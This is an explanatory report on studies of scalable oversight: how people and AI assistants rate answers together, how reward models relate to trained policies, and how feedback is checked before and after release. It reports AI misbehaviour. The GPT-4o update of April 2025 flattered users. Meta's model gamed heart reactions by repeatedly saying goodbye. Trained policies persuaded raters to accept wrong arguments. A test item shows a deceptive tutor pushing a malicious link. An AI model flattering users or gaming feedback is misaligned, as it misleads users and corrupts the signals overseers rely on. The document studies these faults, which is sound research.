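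Results varied widely around these averages. They tended to be better when people and AI divided the work, though other features of those experiments may explain this. An earlier meta-analysis by the same researchers, which *Confirmation bias* (2025) summarises, found losses on decision tasks and gains on content-creation tasks. Combinations also tended to outperform both humans alone and AI alone when the humans were better than the AI. Neither finding is encouraging for a developer who wants to assist raters, because rating answers is a decision task and the AI is often the better judge. Two large studies from 2026 give more detail because they tested the same kinds of help on many judging tasks.

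### Routing with few corrections to find

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (May 2026) used 1,886 items from nine datasets covering science, fact-finding, long texts, logic puzzles and deceptive behaviour by AI assistants. About 420 paid raters without special expertise answered the items. The raters could search the web and use other AI tools, as long as they did not rely on AI alone. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered the same items.

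On 952 items, the majority of raters was right 49.9% of the time and the AI 68.9%. Both were right on 41.0% of items, only the AI on 27.9%, only the humans on 8.9%, and neither on 22.2%. Picking the right answer whenever either source had it would therefore score 68.9 + 8.9 = 77.8%. Routing items by confidence scored 69.3%, about four more right answers than the AI alone, a difference that could easily be chance.

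Routing failed because the AI's confidence was a poor guide to where people could correct it. On the 85 items that only people got right, its average confidence was 65%, not far below the 77–81% on items it got right. Routing sent only 9 of the 85 to people. Even the best threshold, chosen with knowledge of the answers, would have reached only 69.5% accuracy.

### Showing candidate answers

The May study also tested two forms of help on items where the AI had low confidence. One showed raters the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Seeing a second answer might make raters less likely to accept the first without thinking, and the second is sometimes correct.

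On the 122 hard items in the test, assistance raised individual raters' accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. About two thirds of the gain came from the 46 items that the AI got right, for which the developer already had the correct answers from the AI. Raters' accuracy on those items rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On the 76 items that the AI got wrong, it rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be due to chance. Raters adopted the AI's suggestion 61% of the time even when the AI was wrong.

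### Splitting a task into parts

In the other form of help, GPT-5-mini divided each question into about nine smaller ones and answered each with a confidence score. A rater answered those with a score below 0.8, about a fifth of them, and could comment on the rest. The model then combined all the answers into a final one. These are the numbers of hard items that each method got right, with majority votes for the human ratings:

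| Type of task | Items | People alone | AI alone | Two candidate answers | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding facts | 20 | 9 | 6 | 6 | 11 |
| Reading a long story | 16 | 6 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Very hard specialist questions | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Logic and other reasoning | 46 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 12 |
| Detecting deception | 17 | 9 | 14 | 13 | 0 |
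| All | 122 | 43 | 46 | 47 | 36 |

Splitting questions into smaller ones suits fact-finding because many of the questions combine several facts, such as who took up a post in the year of two other events, and a person can look up each fact separately. Still, the gain over people alone was only two items. On the stories, splitting matched the AI's own score, but almost none of the smaller questions went to a person, so the gain over people alone came almost entirely from the AI's reading of the story.

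The method got all 17 deception items wrong. In one, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The model divided the conversation into ten questions about matters such as weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away, but none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. The method failed on the science questions for a different reason. Raters had to weigh several pieces of expert knowledge together, and on some questions the AI answered every part confidently but wrongly, leaving nothing for the rater to do.

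### A larger test with stronger models

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026) tested revised versions of both methods on 3,957 items from eight datasets, with 35,613 judgments from 416 raters. Three people judged each item without help, three with candidate answers and three with splitting. The most common answer in each group counted as the human answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote up to three candidate answers per item, which raters saw in random order and without confidence scores. Gemini 3 Flash did the splitting, and this time it had to explain how each part related to the original question.

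Without help, the humans were right on 62.5% of items and Sonnet on 65.3%. The humans corrected Sonnet on 12.7% of items, so a perfect chooser would score 78.0%. (The researchers picked datasets on which a test model scored below 70%, so these figures do not show how accurate AI is in general.)

Help barely changed the humans' average accuracy, which was 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with splitting. But their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with Sonnet's candidate answers on the items that Sonnet got wrong, and from 36.2% to 21.8% with splitting on the items that Gemini got wrong.

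### How average accuracy can rise while corrections fall

Sorting the items by who was right explains how both changes can happen at once. These shares, calculated from the study's figures, compare the human answers with Gemini's:

| Outcome | People without help | People with splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 49.3% | 56.5% |
| Only the humans right | 13.2% | 8.0% |
| Only Gemini right | 14.2% | 6.9% |
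| Both wrong | 23.4% | 28.6% |
| **Human accuracy** | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| **Perfect chooser** | 76.6% | 71.4% |

(The first column adds up to 100.1% because of rounding.)

With splitting, the humans agreed with Gemini more often. This added about 7 points to their overall accuracy from items Gemini got right and subtracted about 5 from items it got wrong, for a net gain of 2 points. That is a small improvement for a developer who uses only the human answers, but a loss for one who uses people to correct Gemini, because the share of items they could correct fell by about two fifths.

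Always choosing the correct source when two sources disagree would beat the better source by the share of items that only the weaker one gets right. With assistance, this advantage fell from 13.2 points over Gemini alone to 6.9 points over the assisted humans. No method of choosing between the sources could recover the difference, because both were now wrong on those items. Code critiques may carry a similar risk, since people working with CriticGPT found no more bugs than CriticGPT did alone.

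These comparisons are observational. Shi and colleagues tested each form of help in a separate study and have no record of assigning raters at random, so the groups may have differed in ability. Over-reliance is still a plausible explanation because it also occurred in the DeepMind study.

The researchers found and corrected two errors that had made comparisons between assisted and unassisted raters unfair. On the factual questions, older data had given the unassisted group about seven ratings per item, compared with three for the assisted groups, which made the unassisted group's vote more accurate. On questions about culture, the software had discarded a quarter of the unassisted answers because of their formatting, but almost none of the answers given with splitting.

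### Gains and losses on individual tasks

The averages combine very different results. The table shows accuracy on seven of the eight tasks, using only the items that the researchers kept for testing:

| Task | People alone | With Sonnet's candidates | With Gemini's splitting | Sonnet alone | Gemini alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When to treat groups of people differently | 38% | 69% | 72% | 84% | 72% |
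| Reasoning puzzles | 40% | 42% | 48% | 49% | 47% |
| Facts about cultures | 71% | 72% | 73% | 73% | 67% |
| Finding facts | 80% | 53% | 77% | 81% | 89% |
| Whether an AI's message is deceptive | 47% | 42% | 48% | 47% | 43% |
| Whether a robot should refuse a task | 85% | 83% | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| Which of two replies a user preferred | 46% | 50% | 45% | 53% | 49% |

Both methods raised human accuracy most on the first task, a test of fairness whose questions came from laws and medical sources. Each added more than 30 points, but accepting Sonnet's answers without any raters would have been more accurate still, so the developer needed human judgment least here. The size of the gain is uncertain because only 13 people did the unassisted ratings.

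On the robot tasks, unaided people were already more accurate than Sonnet, and help made them slightly less accurate. When a plan was unsafe and described in detail, they correctly rejected it 89.7% of the time without help, 81.2% with candidate answers, and 84.9% with splitting. They became more accurate on safe plans, so their overall accuracy fell by much less. A developer training a model to refuse dangerous requests would care more about accuracy on the unsafe plans.

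Raters still over-relied on Sonnet's preferred answer when they were shown alternatives. When that answer was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who picked a candidate chose the right one only 11% of the time in the task on deceptive messages and 16% in the task on users' preferences. In one conversation, an AI gave an answer that assumed the user was male, then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three unassisted raters called this deceptive. Sonnet's candidates included a confident argument that the message was truthful and a tentative one that it was not, and two of the three assisted raters chose the confident argument.

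On the questions about culture, splitting also left raters mostly reviewing Gemini's answers, because Gemini had filled in 96% of the parts in advance. Large increases in the time raters took often brought no gain in accuracy.

### Different errors, and confidence that finds them

People can correct an AI only if the two make different errors. The share of items that only the humans get right is

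$$P(\text{only humans right}) = P(\text{humans right}) \times P(\text{AI wrong}) - C$$

where C measures how much more often both are wrong than they would be if their errors were independent. For unassisted people and Gemini, the product is 0.625 × 0.366 = 22.9%, and the actual share is 13.2%, so C is 9.7 points. With splitting, C rises to 15.6 points.

Even so, the two models' errors overlapped less with people's errors than with each other's. Someone who always picked the correct answer when either source gave it would score 78–79% on the test items by choosing between the humans and either model, but 75% by choosing between Sonnet and Gemini. A second AI of similar accuracy is therefore a weaker check than a group of people, although it costs much less.

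Finding the useful human answers is harder. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of datasets, models, confidence measures and forms of help. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the results, routing averaged 0.3 points below whichever was more accurate, the humans or the AI. Routing did help for some combinations. For example, routing between Sonnet and unassisted people raised accuracy on fact-finding from 81.2% to 86.2%. Fact-finding accuracy also rose slightly in the May study, from 86.7% to 88.3%, so this may be one of the better tasks for routing. But routing could add almost nothing with Gemini, which was right on 89% of these questions.

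For routing to work, confidence has to be higher on right answers than on wrong ones. If an AI is right on 65% of items and reports 65% confidence on all of them, its confidence is accurate on average but can't help choose which items people should check. A common measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 50% for a score that does no better than chance. It was 73% for Sonnet and 68% for Gemini. In the May study, it was about 80% on a general sample but only about 50% on deception.

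Asking the AI the same question several times doesn't help if it repeats its mistake. On unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times on 39 items that people got right. Because its answers agreed, those items look like its most reliable ones.

A developer could instead route tasks by type, but patterns from one set of tasks may not hold in another. In the May study, for example, people were good at noticing social manipulation and the AI was good at noticing suspicious links. For the October study, the researchers turned such patterns into written rules and had a language model apply them. On average, this scored about a point lower than the AI alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

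Assistance can also distort the routing. Raters who used splitting reported higher confidence, so the routing used their answers more often. The combined answers were 0.5 points less accurate than those with unassisted raters, though this difference could also be due to chance.

### Whether the assistant has the needed information

*Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) identifies two sources of complementarity, which are differences in information and differences in ability between people and AI. An assistant with less information than the rater can easily lower the rater's accuracy. In the October study, Sonnet wrote its candidate answers to the fact-finding questions without searching the web. Across all 300 questions, human accuracy was 26.3 points lower with the candidates than without them, probably because raters relied on Sonnet's guesses instead of looking up the answers.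 The version of Sonnet that scored 81% alone could search the web, so a model's test score can greatly overstate its usefulness as an assistant with fewer tools.

Raters also need to be able to check what the assistant tells them. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested this on two kinds of problem, with items chosen so that the AI was right 60% of the time. On visual puzzles, adding a written explanation to the AI's answer brought no significant gain, and raters found the right answer in only 16% of the cases where the AI was wrong. On logic questions from a law school entrance test, raters corrected the AI's wrong answers 47.5% of the time with an explanation and 27.5% without one. Their overall accuracy was 72.5%, higher than the AI's.

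Explanations may have helped on the verbal problems because a reader can compare a verbal argument with the text of the question. Each group had only 20 people, and the two experiments used different AI models, so the type of problem may not be the only cause of the difference. Still, the result shows that explanations can sometimes help people notice errors, although they encouraged over-reliance in the DeepMind study.

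### Judgments without a known answer

Nearly all the tasks in the May and October studies have an answer that the researchers could establish independently, unlike many comparisons used to train language models. In the October task closest to those comparisons, raters and Sonnet judged which of two replies a user had preferred, and the user's own choice counted as correct. Unassisted raters matched that choice on 46% of the test items and Sonnet on 53%, so neither predicted it well.

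One example shows why these scores are hard to interpret. A user asked about harmful effects of music on hormones, and one reply ended by asking whether the effects resembled what the user had seen in a movie. The user preferred this reply, as did all three unassisted raters. With splitting, Gemini wrote that the user had not mentioned a movie and that the reference was irrelevant, and all three raters chose the other reply. But the task left out the earlier conversation, where the user may well have mentioned the movie. Gemini's objection was reasonable given the text it had, and the raters could not have known that it might be wrong.

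For open-ended preferences, a developer also can't fill in the table of outcomes, because which response is right may differ between users. The developer could at least check whether assistance moves raters towards the original user's preference or towards the AI's, by showing each rater the whole conversation and having that user rate some of the same pairs.

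## Checking the trained model before and after release

A correction can improve the labels, the reward model or the raters' judgments without producing a better policy. McAleese and colleagues only assumed that CriticGPT would lead to a better policy, and the Skywork annotation experiment measured only reward models. A developer has to train a policy with the correction and examine its outputs to find out whether the correction helped.

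### Why a more accurate reward model may not train a better policy

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models. They used a separate reward model as a stand-in for true quality, both to grade the 13 for accuracy and to measure how much each language model improved. The rank correlation between accuracy and improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The trends were similar when a GPT model judged the trained language models' answers.

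One reason is that training reinforces an answer in proportion to how often the policy already writes it. In the simplest case that Shang and colleagues analyse, an answer's logit (the number that the model converts into a probability) changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\text{logit}(y) = \pi(y)\,\big[r(y) - \bar r\,\big]$$

where r̄ is the policy's current average reward. Suppose a model writes a mediocre answer 30% of the time, an excellent one 1% of the time and bad ones otherwise, and their true values are 0.8, 1 and −1. The average is −0.44. The mediocre answer's logit grows at 0.3 × 1.24 = 0.37 and the excellent one's at only 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014. The mediocre answer takes over, and progress nearly stops once the model writes little else.

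A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre answer −1 would avoid this delay, even though a benchmark would count the score as an error. The average would then be −0.98, so the mediocre answer's logit would shrink slightly while the excellent one's grew. Other errors hardly matter, such as wrong scores for answers that the policy almost never writes. The proofs cover a simplified policy with no KL penalty. The mediocre answer only delays the excellent one in this example, but Shang and colleagues also prove that the policy may never reach the best answer if reinforcing the mediocre one directly lowers the best one's logit.

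Shang and colleagues also tried a measure of accuracy that ignores a wrong ranking if the rejected answers score below the policy's average. It usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlation with improvement was still below 0.4.

The results of RLHF also depend on the match between reward model and policy. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that its benchmark scores predicted results well when a reward model only picked the best of several answers. In RLHF, however, the highest-scoring reward model was not always the best choice, and results could be much worse when the reward model and the policy came from different model families. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the best reward models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the results of training with them.

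### Training with and without the correction

The most direct test is to train two policies from the same starting model, with the same prompts and settings, and apply the correction to only one of them. Both then answer new prompts. Experts compare the answers without knowing which policy wrote them, ordinary raters judge the same answers under their usual conditions, and the developer counts how often the unwanted feature appears in each policy's answers.

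Developers should compare the corrected and uncorrected policies at about the same KL divergence from the reference model, because a correction can have the same effect as a smaller β. Suppose the corrected policy answers 84% of questions correctly and the uncorrected one 80%, but the corrected policy has moved twice as far. If the uncorrected policy also reaches 84% with longer training, the correction added nothing. Saving each policy at several points during training lets developers compare versions at similar distances.

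Raters and AI judges tend to favour long answers, so the developer should also control for length. They can compare answers of similar length or adjust the win rate statistically. In a related check on style, *RM-Bench* (2024) compared policies trained on the same data with different reward models, and measured how far each policy's results dropped once the evaluation controlled for style. The drop was smaller for policies whose reward models had done well on the benchmark's hard cases. When a correction is meant to shorten answers, the developer should report results with and without the length control, since the control would hide the intended effect.

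Experts, raters and the count of the feature can point in different directions:

| Experts' view of the corrected policy | Raters' approval | Unwanted feature | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Same or higher | Rarer | The correction worked |
| No better | Higher | As common as before, or more so | The policy became more persuasive |
| Better | Lower | Rarer | Raters liked the feature, but the answers are better without it |
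| Worse | Higher or lower | Rarer | The correction went too far or strengthened another fault |

Asking raters how confident they are may not reveal that a policy is persuading them to accept wrong arguments. On the reading questions, Wen and colleagues found that raters more often accepted wrong arguments with complete confidence after the policy was trained.

The test also needs enough judgments. With 400 prompts, a win rate has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so a result of 53% could easily be chance. Mistakes by the experts also shrink the measured difference. If they err at random on 20% of pairs, a true win rate of 60% appears as 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56%.

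In *CharacterFlywheel*, a report on Meta's chatbot characters, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) show that noise in human ratings can hide a reward model's improvement. They tested a reward model before and after training it on new comparisons. Its accuracy rose only from 59.0% to 60.2% when measured against one randomly chosen rater per pair, but from 66.8% to 71.0% on pairs where three raters agreed. Testing on unanimous pairs makes an improvement easier to see, but it leaves out the contested pairs, where a correction may do the most harm.

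Training runs also differ by chance, so one run of each kind is weak evidence. Shang and colleagues averaged three runs for every combination of language model and reward model, which takes a lot of compute for a large model but is feasible for a small trial.

### Updating the judge during training

An initially accurate reward model or AI judge can become less accurate as the policy changes. At Meta, a reward model trained on comparisons collected up to September 2024 ranked 72.5% of that batch correctly but only 57.2% of the batch from October. New topics may explain part of the drop.

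Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, studied how to keep a judge useful with few expert judgments. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, to write short stories, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in AI alignment research. In each case, a copy of the same model judged the answers during training. Two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for the plans, stood in for the human expert.

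One method leaves the judge's weights alone and changes its instructions:

1. The policy writes new answers, and the expert criticises and scores them.
2. The expert model turns some of these criticisms into detailed scoring instructions. It writes 10 or 20 versions, and the three that agree best with the expert on other answers together form the judge.
3. The policy trains against this judge for 50 steps.
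4. The expert scores 100 new answers. If the average has fallen by a standard deviation or more, the policy has over-optimised, so training stops and the process returns to step 1. Otherwise it returns to step 3.

Ye and Benton check this often because they found over-optimisation hard to reverse.

In their other method, the judge itself learns to reproduce the expert's written criticism and scores. They collect new expert feedback at fixed intervals of a few hundred steps, rather than waiting for over-optimisation, and train the judge on it.

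They measured success against a policy trained directly on the expert's scores, which needed on the order of 100,000 expert judgments:

$$\text{share of gap recovered} = \frac{S_{\text{method}} - S_{\text{start}}}{S_{\text{expert-trained}} - S_{\text{start}}}$$

Each S is an average of the expert's scores, out of 100. The full gap was 39 points for the stories and 18 for the research plans, so recovering 80% of the gap for stories means gaining about 31 points.

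| How the judge used expert feedback | Qwen3-8B, gap recovered | Expert samples saved | Haiku 4.5, gap recovered | Expert samples saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 8% | – | 39% | – |
| New instructions | up to 35% | 50 times fewer | up to 35% | 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning, fewer samples | about 80% | up to 20 times fewer | – | – |
| Fine-tuning, full recovery | 100% | 3 times fewer | 100% | 10 times fewer |

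(The figures for the judge without updates come from the best point in training, which Ye and Benton located with the expert's help.)

New instructions helped Qwen3-8B but gave Haiku 4.5 no advantage over the original judge, while fine-tuning worked for both. The written criticism was essential to fine-tuning. A judge trained only on the expert's scores, with as much data as the most expensive fine-tuned version, let the policy over-optimise within 200 steps of every update. Recording raters' reasons may therefore be worth the extra time, at least if those reasons are as detailed as the AI expert's.

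The judge also had to learn from the trained policy's answers. When Ye and Benton restarted training from the original Qwen model, judges from later rounds recovered the full gap, but the judge trained only on the original model's answers did not. Measuring agreement between the judge and the expert did not reliably reveal problems, because the expert's scores sometimes fell while the two still agreed more often than chance.

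A human expert could give less favourable results. Even the version for stories that needed the fewest expert judgments used about 3,000, which would take a person 500 hours at ten minutes each. Several human experts would disagree with one another more than one AI model does with itself. The same AI expert guided the training and graded the result, so outputs that matched a flaw in its taste would score as improvements. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice.

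### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A developer can run many tests before release and still miss a fault if none of them measures it. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

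In a detailed account published on 2 May, OpenAI attributed the sycophancy partly to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The update added a reward signal based on these clicks and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers. The account describes no training run that left out only the clicks, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy they caused.

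An invented example shows how changes that seem harmless alone can do this. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 0.2 below an equally good plain one, and two changes each add 0.15 in favour of flattery. For a model that starts with an even mix and trains at β = 0.1, the results are:

| Changes included | Advantage of the flattering answer | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|
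| Neither | −0.20 | 12% |
| One | −0.05 | 38% |
| Both | +0.10 | 73% |

A test for flattery would detect the rise to 38% after a single change. OpenAI had no such test in its release process. Its offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, and its safety tests mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which randomly gives some people the new model and others the old one, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. That test relied on clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage. Flattery can raise all three, so the test had the same weakness as the new reward signal.

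Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, although the company had not asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because of positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

After the incident, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and let behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, block a release. It committed to blocking releases based on testers' impressions, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an early trial for users who want to give direct feedback.

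A few days earlier, in a shorter statement titled *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That could discourage flattery that people tire of, but it would do less about false reassurance, because a user who never discovers the error may stay satisfied.

### Later evidence on feedback from users

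Meta tested the effect of user feedback in isolation. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would react to an answer with a heart. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight on this prediction. The helpfulness and safety rewards had weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in all three.

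| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart reactions from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Average length | – | +1% | −2% |

The reactions come from an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version. Users put hearts on about one answer in 1,000, so the 28% rise means about 1,280 hearts per million answers instead of 1,000. The 9.7% rise is less certain (p = 0.034), particularly because the calculation treats prompts from the same user as independent. The helpfulness figures come from another reward model, so a comparison by experts might show a smaller or larger loss.

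The model learned to say goodbye because people often leave a heart at the end of a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. With the highest weight on hearts, the model sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who had typed only gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Length hardly changed, so a developer who checked only for longer answers would have missed these changes.

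The reward model predicted hearts accurately. Across ten earlier models that had not trained on its predictions, the average prediction had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts from real users. But the same reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones.

Nie and colleagues found further problems with thumbs-up clicks on Meta's chatbot characters. Users often skipped the button when the model asked a useful clarifying question and clicked it after the final answer, so a reward model trained on clicks scored long answers above clarifying questions. Users also clicked often at the end of conversations, where flattery is common. The share of positive clicks varied with the activity, such as romantic role-play or making images, so the reward model could predict clicks from the topic without assessing the answer. The team therefore did not train the policy directly on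 clicks and used them only as an extra score when choosing which sampled answers to imitate.

Meta over-optimised one release even though paid annotators' preferences were the main reward. The reward model trained on user conversations scored version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, while the one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, the number of people engaging barely changed, and engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now aim to keep the win rate on the user-trained reward model below 65%. That limit comes from a handful of releases of one product, so other developers would need to find their own, but they can also use a large disagreement between two reward models as an easy-to-check warning sign.

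They also hid emojis from the reward model to try to keep the policy from learning to use more of them. The average number per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute this to the policy copying the style of earlier messages in the training conversations. The reward model may also have favoured a cheerful tone that tends to come with emojis. Removing emojis from the earlier messages too would help separate the two explanations.

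Meta judged these releases by how much people used the characters, and seven of the eight releases after launch increased engagement. Higher engagement doesn't establish that the answers became better for users. The share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60% over 15 versions, which Nie and colleagues count as progress, but flattery would also raise that share. Their list of the most important response metrics doesn't include a measure of sycophancy.

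### A code reviewer in daily use

Assistants that look for errors also need testing in real work. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., December 2025) describes a reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of Codex, its programming agent. The reviewer reads a proposed change to a program and comments on possible bugs. Unlike CriticGPT, it can search the whole codebase and run code, which helped it find more serious problems with fewer false alarms. By October 2025, it was reviewing every change inside OpenAI and more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company.

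Programmers ignore a reviewer that wastes their time, so the team accepted that it would miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms. A comment is worth showing if this quantity is positive:

$$P(\text{correct}) \times C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{verification}} - P(\text{incorrect}) \times C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

C_saved is the cost that a correct comment avoids, C_verification is the cost of checking the comment, and C_false alarm is the further damage if it is wrong, such as an unnecessary edit or lost trust. Here are two comments with invented costs, in minutes of a programmer's time:

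| | Change may delete customer data | Variable name is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the comment is correct | 60% | 90% |
| Saved if correct | 300 | 5 |
| Cost of checking | 15 | 5 |
| Further cost if wrong | 20 | 20 |
| Expected benefit | 0.6 × 300 − 15 − 0.4 × 20 = **157** | 0.9 × 5 − 5 − 0.1 × 20 = **−2.5** |

The reviewer should show the comment about customer data and leave out the one about the name, even though the latter is more likely to be correct. Setting the benefit to zero gives the lowest probability at which a comment is worth showing:

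$$P_{\min} = \frac{C_{\text{verification}} + C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{saved}} + C_{\text{false alarm}}}$$

This is 11% for the data warning and 100% for the variable name, so even a comment about the variable name that was certain to be correct would only break even.

False alarms do less harm when an automated reviewer scores programs during training, because no programmer has to read them. Suppose the data warning has only a 5% chance of being correct. Showing it to a programmer has an expected benefit of 15 − 15 − 19 = −19 minutes. In training, if checking takes no time and a false alarm does as much harm as losing two minutes, the expected benefit is 15 − 1.9, or about +13 minutes.

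Trębacz and colleagues therefore recommend separate reviewers for training and deployment. The training reviewer should catch as many errors as possible, and it can use information about the task that a deployed reviewer has to guess. False alarms in training still do some harm, since a model trained against an over-sensitive reviewer may learn to write overly cautious code. A critique model that helps raters falls between the two because people check its comments, as in deployment, but the errors it misses go into the training data.

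### What acceptance rates cannot prove

Programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, and more than 80% of their reactions to comments were positive. Many programmers therefore found the comments worth acting on, but the share of comments that were correct could be higher or lower than 52.7%. A programmer may follow a mistaken comment, especially since Codex often helps make the change, or may put off dealing with a correct one.

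Even experts find it hard to tell which comments are correct. In a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz said that experienced engineers hired for the evaluation struggled to judge comments on code they didn't maintain. She had also dismissed comments on her own code, and it took her an hour of investigation to realise they were right.

An acceptance rate also leaves out the bugs that the reviewer missed. If there are 100 serious bugs and each accepted comment fixes a different one, a cautious reviewer that makes 60 comments with 53% accepted fixes about 32 bugs, while a more thorough one that makes 200 comments with 40% accepted fixes 80. The team also tested the reviewer on bugs that people had already found, but that test could not measure how many other bugs it missed.

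Comparing acceptance rates is risky for the same reason. Programmers acted on 46% of the reviewer's comments on code written entirely by Codex and 53% of its comments on human-written code. Trębacz and colleagues take the similar rates as a sign that the reviewer still works on AI-written code. But the two kinds of code may contain different bugs, and the reviewer and the code generator share an underlying model, so they may miss the same bugs. In the test on known bugs, the reviewer consistently found a smaller share of those in AI-written code, and its performance on that code fell faster when it had less computing time.

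Programmers may also check their own work less carefully once they trust the reviewer. Trębacz reported that some were already treating a clean review as proof that code was safe. OpenAI has seen fewer changes that later needed a bug fix. This is better evidence than acceptance, but the programmers and the coding models may also have improved over the same period.

A randomised trial would separate these explanations. On low-risk projects, a company could hide the reviewer's comments for a random half of the changes and count the bugs found in each half over the following months. It could also insert known bugs into test copies of the code and measure how many of them programmers catch with and without the reviewer. The company would need to repeat the trial as programmers gain experience, because the DeepMind fact-checkers no longer benefited from the AI's evidence once they had more practice.
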